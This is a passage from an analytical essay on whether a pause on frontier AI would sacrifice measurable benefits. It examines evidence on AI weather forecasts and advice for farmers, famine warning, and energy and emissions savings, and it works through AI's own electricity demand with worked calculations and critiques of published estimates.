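Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helps to lead the Chicago forecasting project, says that AI forecasts are "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested". The university's announcement gives no calculation, but the published numbers allow a rough one. At 2.7 cents per farmer, a hundredfold return requires an average gain of

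100 × $0.027 = $2.70.

The smallest gain in the trials was about $5. Kremer would be right if the average recipient in India gained at least $2.70. That seems plausible, but it is inferred from other forecasts in other places, and the average includes recipients who deleted the message or got it too late. A high ratio of benefit to cost is also easy to reach when the cost per recipient is a few cents. A gain of $2.70 each would total about $105 million, which is excellent value for $1 million but small for a country with more than 100 million farmers.

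The other claim, that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers’ annual incomes", is much harder to support. The university's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative attributes this result to research from the University of Chicago, presumably the Telangana trial. For that trial, the Innovation Commission reports 7 per cent more food consumption and a rise in a general index of welfare. Households whose incomes had nearly doubled would normally show a bigger change. One measure of income may have doubled for one group of farmers, but that would not fairly describe the average farmer's gain.

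*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites a similar figure from a World Bank report, which credits AI forecasts with saving small farmers there a maximum of $560. If the figure comes from the same trial, as the location suggests, the forecast didn't come from one of the new AI models either.

### Would a pause affect the forecasts?

AIFS and NeuralGCM are existing narrow AI models, and none of the pause proposals described so far would stop anyone from using them. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), which promises $60 million to bring forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, says that "frontier AI" has transformed weather forecasting, but weather models are not the kind of frontier model these proposals would pause.

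Training new weather models could run into some of the rules. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, one of the six models in the comparison, on 32 of its TPU v4 chips for about four weeks. At the chips' theoretical top speed that would be

32 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 2.4 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP,

and the true figure is probably half of that or less. This is around the level at which the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require inspectors' approval, and about a hundredth of the level at which it would ban the training altogether. A successor to GraphCast might therefore involve paperwork, but would probably be allowed.

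A loss of investment also threatens forecasts less than it threatens most AI products. The Innovation Commission explains that private firms struggle to sell forecasts to farmers because farmers share them with neighbours for free. Governments, development banks and charities pay instead. Still, Google built NeuralGCM, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so a pause that cut the value of AI companies could leave less money for this work.

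### Advice by phone and chatbot

Advice on what to plant and how to treat pests has a longer record than AI forecasts. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, in *Realizing the potential of digital development* (2019), pooled trials of farm advice sent by ordinary text and voice messages, without AI, and found that it raised yields by about 4 per cent. The Innovation Commission reports that Odisha's advice service cost only $0.76 per farmer a year when it served 1.4 million people and less than $0.20 when it served 5 million.

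Chatbots might do better, because a farmer can ask about a particular field. So far their operators mostly report how many people use them. The OpenAI Foundation says that FarmerChat, an advice app from the nonprofit Digital Green, has more than 2.1 million users. India's Kisan e-Mitra had answered over 9.3 million questions by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, but it was built to explain government payments, loans and crop insurance. Those answers are useful to a family short of money, but the number of questions answered doesn't measure any effect on yields.

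Chatbots are the use of AI in farming today most closely connected to frontier models, since they rely on general language models. A better model might handle regional languages and unusual questions better, so a pause would do some harm. The harm would probably be modest at first, because a chatbot also needs correct local information about soils, prices and pests, which a newer language model doesn't supply.

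The same government publication describes narrower tools. More than 10,000 farm advisers use a system that identifies pests from photographs, covering 66 crops. In Tamil Nadu, about 3,500 farmers control irrigation with sensors and software from a start-up called Farm Again, and together they save over 400,000 cubic metres of water a year. One farmer's coconut yield doubled. The publication gives no comparison group for any of these results, and its emissions figure looks wrong. It says the system saves 175,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and avoids 20,000 tonnes of CO2e, but generating that much electricity in India emits only about 125 tonnes. The publication doesn't explain where the rest of the reduction would come from.

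### Spraying, breeding and food waste

Some of the clearest figures on AI's benefits to farming come from targeted spraying. Cameras on a sprayer's boom photograph the ground, an image classifier picks out the weeds, and only the nozzles above them open. Deere, the American machinery maker, reported that its See & Spray machines cut herbicide use by an average of 59 per cent on more than a million acres in 2024, and by nearly 50 per cent on about five million acres in 2025. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the amount sprayed with what it would have taken to spray the whole field. The saving should be largest where weeds are sparse. The classifier runs on processors aboard the machine, so a pause on frontier models would not affect it. Targeted spraying saves large farms chemicals and money but adds little food.

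Crop breeding could matter more for harvests, but the contribution of recent AI is harder to find. Breeders have used DNA for about two decades to predict which seedlings are worth growing, mostly with fairly simple statistics. *A review of deep learning applications for genomic selection* (Montesinos-López et al., 2021) found no clear advantage in accuracy for deep learning over the older methods. Newer tools that design proteins or plan experiments may change this, and breeding is probably where stronger models have the most to offer in farming. Alternative proteins, whose main promise is lower emissions, could benefit in the same way. Any new crop variety still needs several seasons of field trials, and some, such as genetically modified crops, also need regulatory approval. If a model arrived two years late, the varieties that depend on it would be delayed too, but this would mostly affect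 harvests in the late 2030s.

The usual system for reducing food waste puts a camera and a scale over a kitchen's bin and shows staff what they throw away. Ingka, the company that runs most IKEA stores, said in 2022 that such tools had helped it more than halve its kitchens' food waste since 2017. This is a before-and-after comparison, and some of the improvement surely came from managers who started paying attention. This kind of image recognition is narrow AI and is already on sale. Its reach is limited because households produced about 60 per cent of the world's food waste in 2022, according to the UN Environment Programme, and few of them will install such a system.

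### Famine warning

Some AI systems predict where people will go hungry. In *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger searched 11.2 million news articles for words that tend to appear before a food crisis. Adding this news data to conventional data improved predictions for districts in 21 countries, up to 12 months ahead. They used older language-processing methods that don't need a frontier model.

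An early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Analysts warned for months before the 2011 famine in Somalia, but most of the aid came after the UN had declared a famine, and about 260,000 people died. In January 2025 the American government's freeze on foreign aid took its famine warning network offline for months. A more accurate model would not have solved either problem.

### Why people go hungry

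About 673 million people, 8.2 per cent of the world's population, went hungry in 2024, according to the UN's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* (2025). About 2.6 billion could not afford a healthy diet. For years, the UN's reports have named the same main causes: conflict, extreme weather and economic downturns, made worse by poverty and inequality. The 2025 edition focuses on the rise in food prices after 2020.

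The *Global Report on Food Crises* (2025), by a group of UN agencies and aid organisations, covers the most urgent cases of hunger. In 2024, acute hunger affected about 295 million people in 53 countries and territories. Conflict was the main cause for about 140 million of them, extreme weather for 96 million and economic shocks for 59 million.

Farming tools can do little for the first group, whose members often cannot reach their fields or a market, but they could help the second. The OpenAI Foundation cites a study of six African countries in which bad weather hit about a third of the plots in a typical year and cut national crop production by an average of 29 per cent. If forecasts and advice prevented even a tenth of that loss, national harvests would rise by several per cent. But no trial has measured an effect on that scale, and forecasts help only with losses that farmers can still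 avoid.

AI affects hunger caused by poverty and prices indirectly. Many of the world's hungry people are small farmers, so a few extra dollars of profit can buy them food even if their harvest doesn't grow. An opponent of a pause could fairly count this as feeding people. The gain is probably similar to what the trials found, which was typically tens of dollars per farmer at most.

### What keeps small farmers from using AI

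Masiwal and colleagues note that tomorrow's forecast in some poor countries is less accurate than next week's forecast in a rich country. AI models could narrow that gap quickly. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026), a ten-day forecast now takes minutes on a single chip.

Delivering the forecast is harder. India's government had the phone numbers of over 100 million farmers and a cheap way to text them. Many countries have no such list, and sending messages costs more there. Radio is a good substitute for texts when a forecast covers a whole region, but not when the advice is about one field. Chatbots usually need an internet connection, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries were online in 2025. Equipment can also be too expensive. Farm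 Again's irrigation system costs 250,000 rupees (nearly $3,000), which is a tenth of the price of imported alternatives but hundreds of times what a typical farmer gained from advice in the Odisha trial.

Paul Winters runs AIM for Scale, which helps governments adopt such tools. In *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services* (Toler), Winters says that "innovation alone is not enough" and that the real challenge is to build services that reach millions of farmers year after year. To build them, governments need phone registers, weather stations, translators and a budget, and they could keep putting all of these in place during a pause on frontier models.

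## Savings in energy, materials and emissions

The measured savings in energy, materials and emissions from AI are mostly modest. When engineers have compared AI with a machine or plant's previous controls, it has typically cut energy use or emissions by 1 to 15 per cent. The best-known claims are far larger, up to several billion tonnes of greenhouse gas a year, but they are projections that assume most of the world uses AI well.

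### Cooling and heating

In 2016 DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records from Google's data centres to recommend settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. At one working centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40 per cent while operators followed the recommendations, and rose again when they stopped. In 2018 Google reported average savings of about 30 per cent from a version that controlled the cooling directly.

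These are the company's own figures, and cooling is a small part of an efficient data centre's electricity use. DeepMind put the saving at 15 per cent of the centre's overhead, meaning everything except the computers. Overhead at Google's centres then added about 12 per cent to what the computers used, so the saving in total electricity would have been about

0.15 × 0.12 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.6 per cent.

The potential savings are larger in ordinary buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) alternated between an AI system and the usual controls at two commercial sites. The AI system used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, similarly estimates in *AI and climate change* that better control of heating, ventilation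 and air conditioning saves around 10 per cent in buildings that already have a management system.

Results from homes are less encouraging. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon and colleagues, 2022) studied field experiments that gave smart thermostats to randomly chosen Californian households. The thermostats had no significant effect on energy use, because people overrode the efficient settings. Newer devices that learn a household's habits may do better, but engineering estimates of savings will probably be too high if they ignore how residents behave.

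### Wind, solar and the grid

Better forecasts of wind and sunshine let grid operators keep fewer fossil-fuelled plants on standby. In DeepMind's best-known result here, its predictions, made 36 hours ahead for 700 megawatts of American wind farms, raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20 per cent. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) repeats this figure. However, DeepMind compared its system with wind farms that made no advance commitments to deliver power, so a conventional forecast would have captured some of the gain. The figure also measures revenue rather than emissions.

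*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), an IEA report, describes several systems already in commercial use. In Chile, a forecasting model up to 15 per cent more accurate than the industry's previous standard has reduced curtailment, which is when operators order wind or solar farms to cut output that the grid cannot take. In India, better solar forecasts have reduced the penalties generators pay for inaccurate predictions. In eight European countries, software adjusts 1.5 million heating and cooling devices when electricity is scarce, and can reduce demand by 2 gigawatts. That is about the output of two large nuclear reactors, but the reduction is available only for short periods.

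AI may also help existing power lines carry more electricity. A line can safely carry more current when the weather cools it, so an operator that tracks the weather can replace the line's fixed limit with a variable one. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation* (2025), most lines could carry 20 to 30 per cent more than their rated maximum for about 90 per cent of the year. This does not necessarily require AI, but AI can help operators decide how to use the extra capacity.

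Many grid operators are not yet ready to use AI to run the grid. The IEA surveyed operators in 13 countries and found that nearly 70 per cent used AI to plan maintenance and operations, but only 23 per cent used it to control the grid in real time. Operators have good reason to be cautious, because AI models can produce answers that break the laws of physics, and regulators require written explanations of operators' decisions, which current systems could not reliably supply.

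### Factories, recycling and water

Software that uses thousands of sensor readings to predict the temperature of cement kilns and blast furnaces can save fuel. In ABB's *How AI is shaping decarbonization pathways in heavy industry* (2025), a co-founder of the software company Carbon Re estimates that the company's system avoids about 10,000 tonnes of carbon a year at each cement plant. A plant that makes a million tonnes of cement emits roughly 600,000 tonnes of CO2, so this would save less than 2 per cent. Most of a cement plant's emissions come from the chemistry of limestone, and no control system can remove those. ABB, which sells industrial automation, mentions steel projects that avoid about 3,000 tonnes a year.

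The consultants Degot, Duranton and colleagues, in *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI* (2021), describe a larger success at a global steelmaker, where AI-based controls helped cut emissions by 3 per cent, or about 230,000 tonnes a year, and save $40 million. Carbon Re, ABB and the consultants all sell these systems or help to install them, and none gives enough detail for an outsider to check the baseline. Still, savings of 1 to 3 per cent are believable, partly because they are small. The money saved also gives factories a reason to adopt the systems even without climate policy.

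In recycling, cameras above a conveyor belt identify materials for sorting machines to pick out. Stern and colleagues credit one company that does this, Greyparrot, with "significantly increasing recycling rates" but don't say by how much. They also report that an AI model that chooses packaging, along with other innovations, has helped Amazon avoid more than 3 million tonnes of material since 2015. That total includes savings from changes that did not involve AI, so the model's share could be anything from a small part to most of it.

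Water companies lose about 126 billion cubic metres a year to leaks, theft and faulty meters, according to a widely used 2019 estimate by Liemberger and Wyatt. Sensors on the pipes can record sounds, and a classifier can distinguish the sound of a leak from traffic or ordinary flow. Vendors usually report how accurate their classifiers are. Measuring the water saved would also require knowing how many leaks a crew with ordinary listening equipment would have found, and how many of the leaks the classifier detected were repaired.

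All of these are narrow systems, so a pause on frontier training would not switch them off.

### New materials

AI could save far more by helping to find materials for cheaper batteries, or more efficient crystals for solar cells, than by improving the controls of a cement kiln. It can search for such materials much faster than people can.

In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Stern and colleagues say that 2.2 million is 45 times the number scientists had previously identified. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained scarce radioactive elements. However, other laboratories had independently made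 736 of the predicted structures.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, drew even harsher criticism. Its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and concluded that it had made none. They attributed the mistake largely to software that misread the X-ray data. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better.

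Other searches have had a more practical aim. Spencer and Singh describe an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation. One candidate could reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent. Such candidates are still far from production, though. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, energy technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market.

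AI could shorten that considerably, and stronger general models might help most at this stage, by planning experiments and interpreting the results. Among AI's uses in energy, materials discovery is probably the one a frontier pause would set back most. But most of the loss would come in the 2040s or later, and nobody has yet measured how much faster materials discovery would reduce emissions.

### How Stern and colleagues reach 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes

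Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt CO2e a year by 2035 in just three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. Theirs is one of the few such estimates in a peer-reviewed journal, and they describe their method in some detail.

New products tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up, so a graph of their market share looks like an S. For each sector the authors drew such a curve from the history of similar technologies. To place a product on the curve, they rated it on three conditions: affordability (its cost relative to alternatives), attractiveness (how well it performs and how much people like it) and accessibility (how easily people can get it). Each rating is one of five colours, from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2), which makes 125 possible combinations. A weighted sum turns the ratings into a maturity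 score:

score = *w*₁ × affordability + *w*₂ × attractiveness + *w*₃ × accessibility.

They used the 2023 ratings to work out which weights were possible, then chose the set that favoured the condition experts thought most important in that sector, which for electricity was affordability. Finally, they rated each product as they expected it to be in 2035 with and without AI, read both market shares off the curve, and took the difference as AI's effect on adoption.

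An invented example shows how sensitive the market share is to the ratings. Let the weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the market share be 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 3 × score)). A product with ratings of 0, 0 and 1 scores 0.2 and has 8 per cent of the market. If AI improves its attractiveness by one colour, the score rises to 0.5 and the share to 18 per cent. If AI also improves affordability by one colour, the score rises to 1 and the share to 50 per cent. The share is then six times its original level because two ratings, both matters of judgement, each moved one step on a five-point scale.

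The method does not measure whether AI would cause those steps. The authors assessed them, and the formula converts their assessment into tonnes. This is a reasonable way to explore what might happen, but the estimate is conditional on AI improving these products as much as the authors assessed.

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (Gt CO2e) | Assumed effect of AI | Annual saving by 2035 (Gt CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
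| Electricity | 15.3 | Solar and wind farms produce up to 20% more from the same capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy, ambitious scenario | 8.7 | Substitutes taste better and have a better texture | 0.9–1.6 |
| Meat and dairy, highly ambitious scenario | 8.7 | Substitutes also cost no more than meat and milk | 1.7–3.0 |
| Cars | 3.2 | More shared travel, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

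The bottom of the range is 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.2, and the top is 1.8 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 5.4.

In electricity, the paper predicts that AI will have little effect on how many solar and wind farms get built, since these are already cheap and popular. The saving would come from getting more electricity out of them, but an increase of 20 per cent looks high. AI cannot increase the wind or sunlight, so much of the gain has to come from reducing curtailment, which is available power that goes unused. If operators now waste a fraction *c* of the available power, using all of it would raise output by *c* ÷ (1 − *c*). A 20 per cent increase would therefore require *c* to be one sixth, or about 17 per cent, and most large markets have wasted less than a tenth. Better maintenance and turbine steering could add something. Curtailment will probably grow as countries build more solar power, but new power lines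 and batteries would also reduce it.

For cars, about 0.4 Gt comes from sharing, because AI matches passengers and vehicles well enough to reduce total driving. Another 0.2 Gt comes from electric cars, whose adoption rises by 25 to 28 percentage points because AI finds cheaper battery materials and better sites for chargers. That is a very large effect to expect by 2035 from research that must first be tested in laboratories and put into production.

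Stern and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out rebound effects, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. The IEA gives the example of people switching from public transport to self-driving cars. Stern and colleagues note that some rebound effects could help, for instance if the energy saved went into capturing carbon. They also leave out all sectors outside the estimate, progress spreading between sectors, and the possibility that AI improves climate policy. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

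The data are not public. Systemiq, the consultancy where several of the authors work, holds them and considers them sensitive. A British research council and two climate foundations, not technology companies, funded the work, although the authors thank Demis Hassabis and another Google executive for feedback. Stern (2024) made the general argument before the paper appeared, in *Green and intelligent*, a guest post on Google's sustainability site.

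### How much depends on alternative proteins

Alternative proteins are substitutes for meat and dairy made from plants, by fermentation or from animal cells grown in a tank. They account for 2.1 Gt of the 2.2 Gt difference between Stern and colleagues' low and high estimates, and for more than half of the high estimate. Without them, AI would save 2.3 to 2.4 Gt. If the substitutes improve but never match the price of meat and milk, AI could save at most 4.0 Gt.

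The projected market shares are high. Without AI, the authors expect alternative proteins to take about 8 to 14 per cent of the market by 2035. With AI this becomes 18 to 33 per cent in the ambitious scenario and 27 to 50 per cent in the highly ambitious one. Multiplying the gain in market share by the sector's 2023 emissions reproduces the published savings almost exactly. At the top of the range, for example,

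(0.50 − 0.14) × 8.7 Gt ≈ 3.1 Gt,

compared with 3.0 in the paper. So the result comes close to treating each kilogram of meat or cheese replaced as if all of its emissions disappeared. Plant-based foods do emit much less than beef, but growing animal cells can take a lot of energy, and the saving is much smaller when the product replaces chicken. If the sector's emissions would otherwise have grown by 2035, that could make up part of the difference.

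Plant-based milks already account for more than a tenth of US retail spending on milk, so people will switch when they like the product enough. Plant-based meat has only about 1 per cent of the US retail meat market, and its sales have fallen since about 2021. The Chilean company NotCo has used machine learning to design plant-based foods for roughly a decade without causing a general move away from meat. Governments can also restrict alternatives to conventional meat. Italy banned meat grown from cells in 2023, and several American states have since done the same.

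AI can probably improve taste and texture by finding proteins that behave like those in meat. The highly ambitious scenario also requires price parity in every product category, which depends on tanks, ingredients and factories as much as on the choice of protein. Nearly everything would have to go well for substitutes to supply half of the world's meat and dairy within nine years.

A pause is also more likely to affect this part of the estimate than the rest, because new protein-design models as large as ESM3 would need an exemption under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A pause that covers only general frontier models would not affect protein-design models.

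### The International Energy Agency's estimates

In its Widespread Adoption Case, published in 2025, the IEA estimated what would happen if whole sectors adopted existing uses of AI by 2035. One example is route planning that cuts a vehicle's fuel use by 5 to 10 per cent. The IEA assumed that governments and companies would overcome most of the present barriers to adoption, but that some would remain and some regions would have poorer digital infrastructure. It left out any discoveries that AI might make.

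On these assumptions, AI would cut CO2 emissions from industry, transport and buildings by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in that year, according to the IEA, as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The saving is less than half of Stern and colleagues' lowest figure, mainly because the IEA does not count new foods or a faster switch to new products.

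The IEA's figure is an estimate of what AI could save if people adopted it widely, not a forecast. People who quote it often omit the IEA's warning that there is "currently no momentum" towards such wide adoption and that, without the right conditions, the effect in 2035 "could be marginal".

Some of the other savings the IEA identifies would help power companies more than the climate. The IEA estimates that better operation of coal and gas plants could avoid another 850 million tonnes of CO2, because the plants would generate 6 to 8 per cent more electricity from the same fuel. But AI-guided maintenance could also keep power plants running for four more years, which would postpone the retirement of 170 gigawatts of coal capacity. The IEA counts this as money saved and suggests it could avoid the need for new plants that would run for decades. Keeping an old coal plant open helps the climate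 if a new coal plant would otherwise be built, but harms it if a wind farm would.

In a 2026 report, Spencer and Singh estimated that AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about as much as Indonesia uses now. Industry accounts for 8 exajoules of the saving. The IEA's summary of the report describes the total as 3 per cent of the energy that homes, vehicles and businesses consume worldwide. Global energy demand grew by about 2 per cent in 2024, so the saving equals about a year and a half of growth at that rate. Spencer and Singh call the saving substantial but small in context, and say that AI cannot replace ordinary efficiency policies.

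They name several barriers to this saving:

- Energy companies most often blame a lack of digital skills among their own staff.
- Useful data sit in old systems that do not work together, and only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption is covered by policies that open up such data.
- Much equipment is not connected. Only 43 per cent of electricity meters are smart, and 10 to 15 per cent of gas meters.
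- Many regulated utilities earn a return on what they spend on equipment, so they make more money from a new power line than from software that would make it unnecessary.

A stronger frontier model would not change how a utility earns its profit, or connect a gas meter. It might help with the messy data and the lack of skills, since a coding agent can do some of the work of a data scientist whom a small utility cannot hire. But existing agents can already do part of that, and most proposals for a pause would leave them in use. The IEA's figure of 13.5 exajoules by 2035 counts only existing applications, so a pause on new frontier models would probably reduce those savings very little. For the same reason, the figure does not rule out much larger benefits from models that don't exist yet.

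Some critics think the IEA is too friendly to technology companies. PC Gamer's *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years* quotes Claude Turmes, a former Luxembourg minister, who called the 2025 report "a welcome gift" to those companies and the Trump administration. His main objection was that the report lacked advice for governments on limiting the harm from data centres, which does not bear on whether its figures are right. The reviewers of the 2026 report included staff from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but also independent specialists in computing's energy use, including Jonathan Koomey and Sasha Luccioni.

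### Where "5 to 10 per cent" came from

The older claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent has a weaker basis than either of these estimates. It started with a 2021 article by Degot and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by that much. The same percentage cut across the world's 53 Gt of emissions would be 2.6 to 5.3 Gt.

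Both client examples in the article fall short of that range. The steelmaker saved 3 per cent because, according to the consultants, it had already made its operations more efficient. They expect savings of 5 to 10 per cent across the steel industry. A large European oil and gas company cut emissions by 1 to 1.5 per cent, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. Those numbers imply total emissions of only about 360,000 tonnes a year, so the system probably covered a single site.

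Large companies that hire consultants are also not typical of the world's sources of emissions. They have sensors, data and staff, while much greenhouse gas comes from cattle, rice fields, cleared forests and household boilers.

The estimate reappeared two years later in *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*, a joint report by BCG and Google (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023). The report attributed the estimate, which was based on client experience, to "a 2021 BCG study" and added a 2030 deadline for the saving. It also defined AI broadly enough to include ordinary statistical analysis of data. Shortly before that year's UN climate summit, two Google executives presented the number as a finding of the new report (Matias and Brandt, *Accelerating climate action with AI*). Google was still using it in April 2025, in a policy document aimed at the European Union.

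Stern and colleagues also cite it, but warn that the earlier studies were not peer-reviewed, did not disclose all their methods and came from companies that sell AI. The other study they mention, by Microsoft and the accountancy firm PwC, used an economic model and estimated 1.5 to 4 per cent. This doesn't prove that the 5 to 10 per cent figure is wrong, but it has been repeated since 2021 without new evidence.

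### Joshi's audit of 154 claims

Ketan Joshi, an analyst and writer on clean energy, traced that claim back to the BCG article. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) then examined such claims more systematically. It collected 154 statements that AI reduces emissions. The statements came from eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, Google's environmental report, and four documents by Microsoft or one of its executives. For each statement, Joshi recorded the type of AI it concerned and the strongest evidence it cited.

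Published academic research supported 26 per cent of the claims. Another 29 per cent cited a company's website or report, 8 per cent cited news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers, and 36 per cent had no citation. Some references were very poor. For example, the reference for the IEA's statement that AI can avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction leads to the website of a cost-estimating firm, where Joshi found no evidence for the statement.

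In the audit, 74 per cent of claims cite no published academic research, so readers of these documents usually cannot check a claim by following its reference. The uncited claims are not necessarily false. A factory can measure its gas use accurately without publishing the result, and some of the best evidence on cooling comes from Google's own tests. Publication also does not guarantee that a claim is correct, as the A-Lab's paper in *Nature* shows.

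Joshi gives an example of an accurate but misleading figure. Google reported that its mapping tool for rooftop solar panels would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times the emissions from running the tool. But that figure includes everything the panels save, rather than only the additional savings due to the tool, and many of those households would have installed panels anyway.

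The audit did not examine the models behind the 3.2 to 5.4 Gt estimate or the IEA's 1.4 Gt, so it does not directly test those figures. Joshi also left out an influential 2019 academic survey of AI's uses for the climate because it does not claim a net benefit. Including it would probably have raised the share with academic support. Stern and colleagues estimate that AI would narrow the gap between present pledges and an ambitious path in three sectors by 36 per cent, which Joshi incorrectly describes as a 36 per cent reduction in global emissions.

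Joshi thanks six organisations for supporting the work: Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth, Climate Action Against Disinformation, Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition and the Green Web Foundation. Most campaign against fossil fuels or for limits on the technology industry's pollution, so they have a stake in the answer, as Google and Microsoft do. Joshi has published the coded claims, so anyone can check the classification.

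The audit's other result matters more for the argument about a pause. Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as prediction and image recognition. The other four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, involved general chatbots and similar products, and Joshi found no case where these had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. The split depends somewhat on definitions, because Joshi counted chatbots built for a narrow purpose as traditional, along with 17 claims whose type was unclear. Without those 17, traditional AI would still account for 133 of the 154 claims, or 86 per cent.

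David Rolnick, who led the 2019 survey, concludes that people can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses the most energy. Spencer and Singh agree that the specialised models are far smaller, but describe more overlap between the two kinds of AI. Designs invented for language models have improved predictions about materials, and researchers and grid operators increasingly use general models to search documents and data. Joshi's sources don't cover savings from frontier models, but they date from 2023 to 2025, before the newest research agents, so this gap is weak evidence about what those agents could achieve.

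## What AI itself consumes

The third premise is that AI's use of electricity, water, land and materials does not cancel what it saves. AI's direct consumption is still a small part of the world's total, though it is growing very fast. Its indirect effects on energy use, through cheaper goods and faster economic growth, could be larger but are much harder to estimate.

### Electricity and emissions

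The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world total. Spencer and Singh expect them to use about 950 TWh, or 3 per cent, in 2030. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, electricity demand from data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025, while global demand grew by 3 per cent. Demand from AI-focused centres, which hold large numbers of specialised chips, grew by 50 per cent.

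Data centres use much of this electricity for work other than AI, such as storing files and streaming video. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies that these centres used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total for all data centres, and that they will account for about two-thirds of the growth to 2030.

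The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be 2 per cent of emissions from electricity, and less than 1 per cent of the greenhouse gases the world emits now. Joshi cites researcher Alex de Vries-Gao's estimate that AI alone caused 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025.

The IEA thinks existing uses of AI could save 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 if people adopted them widely. A quarter of that saving would offset the 350 million tonnes from all data centres, including those that do no AI work. But the savings are less certain than the emissions, because companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on wide adoption.

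### Why the total rises as each task gets cheaper

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the twelve months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a microwave oven for about a second.

Total consumption is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the energy per task falls to a tenth and total consumption still rises by half, the centres must be doing

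1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15 times as much work.

The increase comes partly from new users and partly from heavier work. In estimates by Spencer and Singh, a simple text answer takes 0.05 to 0.31 watt-hours of chip electricity, while an agent that reasons at length and calls a model four to six times takes about 50 watt-hours. Someone who replaces twenty text questions a day with one such job therefore uses at least eight times as much electricity. Agents can also work when nobody is waiting for an answer, so the hours people spend at a screen no longer limit demand.

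Efficiency adds to demand by making AI cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when the extra use exceeds the saving. In the near term, the supply of equipment limits growth more than efficiency does. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will probably remain scarce until at least late 2027, and a grid connection can take five to ten years. Forecasts of electricity use vary more after 2030, and the IEA's four cases for 2035 range from about 940 to 1,640 TWh.

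### Training, use and type of AI

Ordinary chatbot questions account for very little of AI's electricity use. Spencer and Singh calculate that ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use only 3.6 TWh a year, at a generous estimate of 1 watt-hour each. The rest of AI's electricity must go to training, video, agents and business software. The companies that publish figures for a single query have not published a breakdown of these uses.

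Spencer and Singh say that the balance has shifted "decisively from training to inference" (the everyday use of finished models), but give no percentages. Google researchers reported that inference used about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Frontier companies probably devote a larger share to development. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on research and training, and Gan's hypothetical company uses half of its computing power to make models more capable. These estimates are compatible because many more organisations run AI than train frontier models.

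The split in energy use between generative and narrow systems is also an estimate. Joshi cites scenarios by Schneider Electric, which sells power equipment to data centres. In these scenarios, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030, so traditional AI would use only about 7 to 14 per cent of their combined total.

### Gas, water, land and materials

Because grid connections are slow, some American developers plan to build gas-fired power stations beside their data centres. Companies have announced more than 100 gigawatts of such plants worldwide, but Spencer and Singh expect only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. In February 2026, construction had not begun on three-quarters of the capacity they could track by satellite.

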